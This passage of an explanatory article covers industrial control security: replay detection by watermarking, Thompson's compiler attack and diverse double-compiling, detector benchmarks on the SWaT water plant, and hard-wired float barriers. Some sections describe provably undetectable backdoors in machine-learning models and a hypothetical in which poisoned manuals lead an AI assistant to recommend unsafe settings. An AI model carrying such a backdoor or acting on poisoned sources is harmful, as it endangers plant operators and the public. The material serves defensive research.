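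| Variance of the random changes | Error variance during a replay | Readings needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never |
| 0.09 | 1.18 | About 560 |
| 1 | 3 | About 5 |

The last column shows how long the average squared error takes to rise three standard deviations above normal. At one reading a second, the smaller changes would expose a replay in about nine minutes. A test that compares the flow directly with the controller's changes would be faster.

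The watermark always makes control slightly worse, even when no one is attacking. In Mo and Sinopoli's model, the loss of performance is proportional to the variance of the changes. A defender can therefore use a stronger watermark and accept poorer control, or use a weaker one and take longer to detect an attack. Researchers have since proposed watermarks that run only part of the time, and schemes that avoid disturbing the plant by altering each sensor's reading before transmission and restoring it on arrival.

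An intruder who can read the commands and predict the flow each would cause can defeat the basic method by including the correct response in his false readings. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues show in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* that the method catches attackers who only eavesdrop, but not those who also work out a model of the system. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about detectors that only watch in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, and recommend that defenders use whatever freedom they have in running the plant. The defender needs something the intruder can't know or can't predict in time.

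Equipment can also rule out the method. The valve on the village tank is either open or shut, so its controller can't adjust it slightly. Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, describe this problem with on-off control in water treatment. They worked on WADI, a small, real water distribution network in Singapore with tanks, pumps and six simulated consumers. In an earlier test there, researchers playing the attacker diverted water while replaying normal readings from every sensor and valve that the detector used, and the detector raised no alarm. Ahmed and colleagues therefore added random changes to valves that can open partway, while trying to keep each consumer's supply at the required level.

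### Programs built with a corrupted compiler

Comparing a controller's program with a trusted copy helps only if that copy was sound when it was built. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a program's source code can't show whether the compiled program is safe.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret way in. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both hidden functions to the new compiler. Its author can then delete every trace of them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong, and recompiling everything from clean source reproduces the tampering. Thompson added that the same trick could be hidden at lower levels, even in the processor's built-in code, where it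 would be even harder to find.

A milder case occurred in 2015, when developers in China downloaded an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool. It secretly added malicious code to their iPhone apps, although their own source code was clean. The altered tool did not reproduce itself, so installing a genuine copy and rebuilding the apps solved the problem.

David A. Wheeler's reply to Thompson, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is called diverse double-compiling. It tests a suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one:

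1. The unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The result should behave like an honest version of the suspect, though its instructions will differ because another compiler produced them.
2. This new compiler compiles the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's own compiled version of that source.

If the suspect compiler adds nothing that isn't in its source, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produce the same output. If it does add something, the files will differ. The unrelated compiler may itself have been tampered with, as long as it doesn't contain a matching trick. To defeat the test, an intruder would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the tester can choose an old or obscure one that the intruder is unlikely to have thought of.

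The method needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source. Wheeler traced some mismatches to ordinary bugs, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to check that source for malicious code. The method is still a strong answer to Thompson, because it turns a problem that seemed hopeless into a comparison that a computer can make. Another answer is to prove properties of the compiled machine code, as researchers did for seL4, so that the proof no longer relies on the compiler. Both methods still depend on the hardware being trustworthy.

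### Backdoors in learned models

A neural network has no readable source code to compare with the finished product, and an outside company may have trained it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir prove that such a company could hide a backdoor that no practical test would find. An intruder who knew the secret could then get any answer they wanted by changing an input very slightly.

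One proof concerns a backdoor hidden from testers who can run the model but can't look inside it. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless tiny details of the input form a valid signature. If each test has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of hitting one, finding it at a billion tests a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Seeing the backdoor triggered doesn't help testers find other inputs that trigger it, because a used signature doesn't reveal how to make another.

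Anyone who could examine the model's calculations might notice the part that checks signatures. Another of their proofs therefore covers testers who can see everything, including the training data. The company follows a standard training method but secretly chooses the method's random numbers in a special way. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. This proof applies only to certain simple kinds of model. It also depends on the cryptographers being right about that problem, as does much of the security of the internet.

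The result also limits formal verification. Suppose a fast tool could prove that small changes to the input never alter an honest model's answers. The same tool would fail on the model with the backdoor and so distinguish the two, which the result rules out. This limit doesn't apply to very small networks, such as the drone controller with 275 parameters, because a tool can search them exhaustively.

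An owner may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule. In the simplest case, the correct answer for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their correct answers. To get the answer for an input *x* that may contain a trigger, the owner picks a random input *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Adding *r* scrambles any trigger in *x*. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most about 2% of the time, and repeating the process with different values of *r* and taking the median removes nearly all of the remaining error.

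This could work for a model that estimates a quantity by a nearly linear rule. Nobody knows such a rule for recognising pedestrians, and adding a random picture to a street scene would make it unreadable. For models that do such tasks, the owner has to control who trains them or limit what they can do.

### Detection tests on a water plant

The most widely used test rig for detecting tampering is SWaT, a small water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It has six stages, including chemical dosing and filtration, and part of its output feeds WADI, a water distribution testbed next door. In December 2015 researchers recorded data from 51 sensors and actuators for 11 days. They ran the plant normally for seven days, then carried out 36 attacks over the next four. Many groups have since trained detection programs on data from the normal days and tested them on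 data from the last four.

In 2017, Jun Inoue and colleagues published an early comparison of a neural network with an older statistical method. The network flagged 68% of the seconds when the plant was under attack, and about 98% of its flags were correct. The older method flagged 70%, and 92.5% of its flags were correct. The plant was under attack for about 12% of the test, so the network raised false alarms in about 0.16% of normal seconds and the older method in about 0.8%.

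Even a false-alarm rate of 0.16% may be too high for a real plant, because it amounts to about 140 seconds of false alarms a day. If each one lasts ten seconds, the staff face 14 a day. A plant that is attacked once in ten years would then have about 50,000 false alarms for every genuine attack.

The 68% is also hard to interpret. One of the 36 attacks lasted more than nine hours and accounts for over half of the total attack time. A program that caught only this attack would still flag more than half of that time. Alarms that sound while the plant is recovering from an attack can also count as false, although an operator would want them.

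Many later studies used a more generous rule, which counts every second of an attack as detected if a program flags any one of them. This rewards guessing, though it seems reasonable because one alarm is enough to alert an operator. A program that flags 1% of all seconds at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack. If all the attacks last ten minutes and take up 12% of the time, the program gets credit for nearly all the attack time, and 93% of its flags seem correct. On the usual combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, it gets 0.96, compared with about 0.02 without the generous rule.

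Siwon Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under the generous rule, random scores could match or beat the best published programs on real test data, including SWaT's. In 2024 M. Saquib Sarfraz and colleagues found that very simple methods did about as well as elaborate neural networks, or better, on SWaT and similar recordings. High scores from studies that used the generous rule are therefore weak evidence that a program can detect tampering.

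Test results depend as much on the choice of attacks as on the scoring. *A False Sense of Security?* (Dominik Kus and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of programs trained on labelled examples of attacks on a laboratory gas pipeline. The programs did very well on the kinds of attack they had seen, but when the researchers left some kinds out of the training, detection of those fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. Programs trained only on normal operation, as most of those tested on SWaT are, avoid this problem. But Alessandro Erba and Nils Ole Tippenhauer, also in 2022, tested six detectors that learn from plant data and found that simple ways of concealing an attack, including replay, generally weakened them, even though the concealment required no knowledge of the plant or the detector.

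Few studies check whether their results carry over to another plant. In 2023, Olav Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 publications and found that each used 1.3 datasets on average. The SWaT recording also covers only 11 days, too short to include most of the repairs, worn pumps and changes of season that would trigger false alarms in a working plant.

In 2016, David Urbina and colleagues proposed a better measure, which compares how much damage an intruder can do without setting off the detector with how often the detector raises false alarms. Suppose the village tank's detector ignores any mismatch below 0.2 centimetres a minute. An intruder who knows this can falsify the reading undetected, but he needs five hours to build up an error of 60 centimetres, the distance from the shut-off level to the rim. Halving the tolerance would increase this to ten hours but cause more false alarms.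 The owner can compare those hours with how often somebody looks into the tank, but couldn't make that comparison with a detection rate of 68%.

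## Designing controllers so that tampering cannot do the worst damage

An intruder who stays within the tolerance of the village tank's detector can flood the site in five hours without setting off an alarm, so the owner can't count on catching him in time. It is safer to assume that he will get in, decide which outcomes must not happen, and guard against each with a barrier that no network message can change. For the tank, those outcomes are a flooded site and a village without water.

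### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which works for the US Department of Energy, has developed this idea into a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, an article for the laboratory, explains that its researchers had spent years closing weaknesses in energy systems before they concluded that nobody could close them all. The method has four steps:

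1. Engineers choose the few functions that must not fail and the attacks that threaten them.
2. They trace everything those functions depend on.
3. They plan the attack themselves, working out where the attacker would strike and what he would need to know.
4. They remove or interrupt the digital route he would take.

INL (2021) stresses that CCE leads to engineering changes as well as better computer security, so that an attacker who gets in can do less damage. WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Security* (2021), a notice for American water companies, summarizes the method as imagining the worst consequence and finding a physical way to make it less likely.

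The first pilot was at the electricity company Florida Power and Light. INL's team targeted its system as an attacker would, then identified engineering changes that would stop a digital attack from spreading through the whole network. Oberhaus calls the trial a success that fundamentally changed how the company ran its digital systems, but gives no measurements. A later project with a natural gas company shows the practical appeal more clearly, because the team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to power stations' gas supply to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

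By July 2025, INL had completed more than 35 such projects and training courses, using over $40 million in federal money. Small water utilities can't expect that much attention, so for ordinary projects INL promotes a broader set of 12 design principles called cyber-informed engineering. Idaho was the first state to offer water utilities financial incentives to use them, according to INL's *Securing water systems against cyber-threats*.

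*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) applies the principles to an imagined pump station that a town wants to control through a cloud service. The supplier develops its software carefully, the cloud company is reputable, and the connection is encrypted, so the plan passes the usual security checks. The engineers then assume that all these protections fail, and find that an intruder could switch the pumps on and off rapidly until they broke, putting the station out of action for 18 months.

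Rapid switching is harmful because an electric motor may draw six times its normal current when it starts. Heating grows with the square of the current, so the windings heat up about 36 times as fast. Lampe and Wright solve this with a timer relay that has no network connection. If the relay enforced five minutes between starts, for example, the intruder could start the motor at most 12 times an hour instead of 900 (once every four seconds).

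The engineers also chose a plain on-off relay for the pump instead of a networked variable-speed drive, which the intruder could have reprogrammed. The relay can't vary the pump's speed, but the town didn't need it to.

### What each barrier costs

In their advice on the Iranian intrusions, the FBI and its partner agencies first recommend that nobody be able to reach a controller directly from the internet. An engineer who used to change settings from home then has to drive to the site, and some maintenance companies depend on remote access. The agencies therefore allow it through a guarded gateway. For sites that use mobile modems, they suggest considering a private mobile network.

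Intruders reached the smaller Polish heat plant through a network of this kind. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) attributes this partly to a faulty configuration, common in Poland, that let any device on the network communicate with any other. A correct configuration would have blocked that route. But a setting is a weaker form of isolation than an unplugged cable, because people can get the setting wrong.

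A one-way link lets data out of a plant without letting commands in. The plant's end has a light source and the office's end has only a light detector, so the office can't send a signal back. The water company can watch the tank from town, but it can't close the valve from there or ask for a lost reading to be resent. People still have to bring in new programs, usually on a laptop or memory stick, which is probably how Stuxnet reached Natanz.

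Many controllers have a physical switch that blocks changes to the program, like the ones left in the wrong position at the Saudi plant. The FBI's advisory recommends keeping it in the "run" position except during updates. Someone must then visit each site to update its controller, which would take a company with 200 pumping stations 400 hours per update at two hours a visit. The switch also locks in whatever program is already loaded, so the agencies advise checking the program first. On many controllers, the switch doesn't block changes to settings that operators need to adjust, so an intruder could still raise the tank's shut-off level to 400 centimetres.

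A controller can also refuse any program that lacks a valid digital signature. This protection depends on keeping the signing key secret. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, and in 2022 the security company Claroty extracted a secret key that Siemens had built into a family of controllers. A signature shows only who approved a program, and an honest engineer can sign one that contains a bug.

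Comparing the running program with a stored copy can reveal unauthorised changes, but Stuxnet defeated this check too, by hiding its code when engineers used an infected computer to read a controller's program. The comparison therefore needs a clean computer and a stored copy that intruders can't reach, and staff have to update that copy after every legitimate change.

A float switch or timer relay has no program to alter. It is cheap to buy, but it does only one thing, someone has to test it, and someone has to go to it with a screwdriver to change its limit.

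Manual operation needs equipment that works without the controller and people to run it. West Yost, an engineering consultancy that applies INL's method to waterworks, recommends hard-wired switches with "hand", "off" and "automatic" positions. Lampe and Wright's town has a contract to staff the pump station by hand for up to two weeks, after which it would need emergency help.

If the village uses an average of 0.25 centimetres of water a minute, a tank filled to 240 centimetres lasts 16 hours. An operator who came every 12 hours would find 60 centimetres left and need about an hour and a half to refill the tank. The work would take only about three hours a day, or 42 hours over two weeks.

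For recovery, the FBI's advisory recommends testing backups, storing them offline and checking that they don't already contain the intruder's changes. A realistic test means loading the backup onto a spare controller and running the plant with it for a while, but few small utilities are likely to have a spare.

### The tank with everything compromised

Suppose an intruder has taken over the tank's controller, the operator's display and the engineer's laptop. Most of the barriers no longer protect the tank reliably:

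| Barrier | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Disconnection from the internet | No. It may cut the intruder off, but his altered program keeps running |
| One-way link | No, for the same reason |
| Physical switch on the controller | Only if it was in the "run" position before he altered the program, and not against changed settings |
| Signed programs | No, if the laptop holds the signing key |
| Comparison with a stored copy | Only with a separate, clean computer, and if the controller reports its program honestly |
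| High float wired to the valve | Yes |
| Overflow pipe | Yes |
| Manual operation | Yes, but the display looks normal, so somebody has to notice the problem at the tank |
| Offline backup | Yes, if staff load it from a clean computer onto a clean controller |

Two floats with no software can prevent both a flood and a dry tank. The magnet that holds the spring-loaded inlet valve open gets power only when this condition is true:

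(the controller commands "open" *or* the level is below 50 centimetres) *and* the level is below 280 centimetres

The "or" is a second wire that bypasses the controller through a switch on a low float. The "and" is a switch in the last stretch of wire before the magnet, worked by a high float. If the intruder keeps commanding "open", the water stops at about 280 centimetres. If he keeps commanding "close", it falls to about 50 and stays there, because the low float opens the valve whenever the level drops further. The village then has little water in reserve but doesn't run out, as long as the inlet can keep up with demand.

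This circuit can still fail if the valve jams, the power goes out or a float sticks. Anyone who drains the tank for cleaning has to disconnect the low float and may forget to reconnect it.

The circuit also protects against only the outcomes on the owner's list. If the same controller dosed chlorine, an intruder could make the water unsafe without changing its level. Lampe and Wright raise this problem in their exercise, where the supplier offers remote control of a chlorinator that staff have always operated by hand. They ask whether the wiring fixes the dose or leaves it adjustable, and how anyone would know the chlorine had gone in.

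### Where safety and security conflict

In a power cut, fire safety requires an electrically locked door to unlock, while security requires it to stay locked. Industrial plants have similar conflicts between safety and security. The international standard IEC 61508 covers the reliability of protective systems, and the IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems.

IEC 61508 defines four safety levels by how often a system fails, while IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the kind of attacker the system must resist. A protective system at safety level 3 should fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers skilled attackers with large resources. No formula converts one scale into the other, because nobody knows how often a skilled attacker will try. The model of protective controller that Triton altered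 was certified for safety level 3, which was good evidence about random faults but almost no evidence about its resistance to intruders.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends a security analysis if deliberate interference is reasonably foreseeable, and refers engineers to IEC 62443 for guidance. The plant still has three practical conflicts to manage.

Security staff want to install software fixes quickly, but IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the effect of every change to a protective system and repeat the affected tests. The FBI's advisory recommends installing updates during planned shutdowns, and perhaps sooner for flaws that attackers are known to use. If a plant shuts down once a year, a fix waits six months on average. Isolating the protective system makes this wait less dangerous, and a plain relay needs no software updates.

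Locking an account after several wrong passwords stops an intruder from guessing, but it can also lock out an operator who mistypes in a crisis. Under IEC 62443, safety takes priority, so security measures should not interfere with essential functions, and accounts needed for those functions should never lock, even briefly. However, this lets intruders keep guessing the passwords for those accounts. An emergency stop button on the wall avoids the problem because it needs no password and nobody can press it remotely.

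Connecting the protective system to the ordinary control network reduces the equipment needed and lets operators see both sets of readings, which can reveal a faulty sensor. It also gives an intruder a path from one system to the other. IEC 61508 requires the ordinary controller to be independent of the protective system, unless engineers treat the controller as a safety system too. IEC 62443 similarly requires engineers to put safety equipment in a separate zone or protect the whole shared zone as safety equipment. This separation can be logical, so it may depend on software settings. A one-way link from the protective system to the operators' screens is a better compromise, because it shows the readings without accepting commands.

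### AI in industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is advice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies on adding AI to industrial plants. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because these can invent plausible but false information. They are more open to simpler models that predict when a machine will need repair, but warn that these become less accurate as a plant changes.

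The agencies ask operators to:

- send data out to the AI rather than give it lasting access to the plant's network
- limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision
- keep conventional automation or manual control ready, and set thresholds for returning to it
- test the AI away from the live plant first
- require suppliers to disclose AI features and let operators disable them

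The advice is sensible, but it is voluntary and comes without test results. The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that plants require, and that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems. They also say it is unclear whether tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

The advice relies heavily on people, but the agencies warn that an AI controlling equipment directly could cause a problem that grows before operators notice it. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

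Human approval can also fail when both the person and the AI rely on the same false information. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant consults manuals and incident records. An intruder corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

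The same attack could work on the village tank. Suppose an intruder changes the tank's depth in the manual from 300 centimetres to 400, and an assistant recommends a shut-off level of 340. The operator checks this against the manual and approves it. The controller carries out a properly authorised command, and only the high float or the overflow pipe prevents a flood.

Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call bounded deployment, which means limiting an AI's permissions, its connections and the harm it can do, and providing a way to undo its actions. They also argue that much security research assumes conditions that plants rarely have, such as models that can be inspected and tests that can be run away from live equipment. Operators often have old machines, suppliers' models they can't examine, and processes they can't stop.

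Sharma and Pursiainen point to two rules that more closely resemble the pair of floats. A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC covers the use of non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including, where relevant, built-in limits that the AI cannot override. Both 2026 papers base their arguments on existing research and rules, and neither tests a design.

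### Evidence that the barriers reduce harm

In 2024 INL asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, how to measure the benefits of cyber-informed engineering. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification* (Rebori-Carretero, Graham et al., 2024) reports that companies rarely share detailed losses from attacks, and that it is hard to find two similar companies where only one has adopted the method. The best way to measure reduced losses would be to compare a company's losses from similar attacks before and after it adopted the method, but such a comparison can't be arranged.

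The missing data matters because the return on a safeguard depends on how likely an attack is. Return on investment is (benefit − cost) ÷ cost. Suppose the tank's wired floats cost $5,000 and last 20 years, and a flood would cost $200,000. If, without the floats, an intruder would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a flood each year, the expected benefit is 20 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $40,000, a return of 700%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is $400, and the owner loses 92% of the money. Nobody can say which probability is closer for a particular village.

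The owner may not need to know how likely tampering is, because the floats also protect against bugs and stuck sensors. If the main float would cause one flood in 20 years, preventing that flood would save 40 times what the circuit costs, and the protection against intruders would add no cost. This argument doesn't apply to signed programs or one-way links, which do little about ordinary faults.

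Rebori-Carretero and colleagues proposed a draft scale instead, which scores an organisation from 1 to 5 on each of the 12 principles. They call the result an "armor class", after a score in the game Dungeons & Dragons. The scale could help a company track how far it has adopted the principles, on the assumption that adopting them reduces harm.

They also cite a 2014 study of American health care, in which protecting electronic records cost about $1.6 million on average before an incident and $11.3 million after one. Those figures are for data rather than machinery, and organisations that act early may differ in other ways from those that wait.

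Real attacks provide some evidence that individual barriers help. In late July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water facilities in Minnesota. In Braham, a town of 1,700 people, they disabled the computerised controls and stopped the well and treatment plant, according to Water Online (2026). Copia (2026), which sells software for managing controllers' programs, reports that residents used water stored in the town's tower. Gravity delivers that water without any software, though the tower would have run dry in a long enough outage. At the Polish heat plant, CERT Polska credits the operators' prompt response with keeping customers supplied. Both attacks caused only temporary shutdowns, so neither shows how much stored water or quick operators would have helped if the intruders had wrecked the pumps or the turbine.

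The HACMS tests on two aircraft are better evidence about containment, but they tested software isolation, and most plants have nothing comparable.

Operators face long lists of security measures. The FBI's advisory alone contains more than a dozen, including strong passwords, firewalls, offline backups and regular reviews of every controller's program. The agencies reasonably chose measures to match the intruders' methods, but they give no figures for how much each one reduces the risk. A waterworks with one part-time operator can't do everything, so it should probably start by disconnecting the controller from the internet and wiring in the floats. Both are cheap, and the floats still work if the disconnection fails.

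The case for the floats rests mostly on an engineering argument that is unusually easy to check. An engineer can trace the wires to confirm that no command reaches the magnet without passing through the high float's switch, then lift the float by hand to see whether the valve closes. Researchers could also give attackers full control of the computers at a test plant such as SWaT and count overflows with and without wired floats. This would measure how much harm the floats prevent during an attack, but not how often real plants will be attacked.
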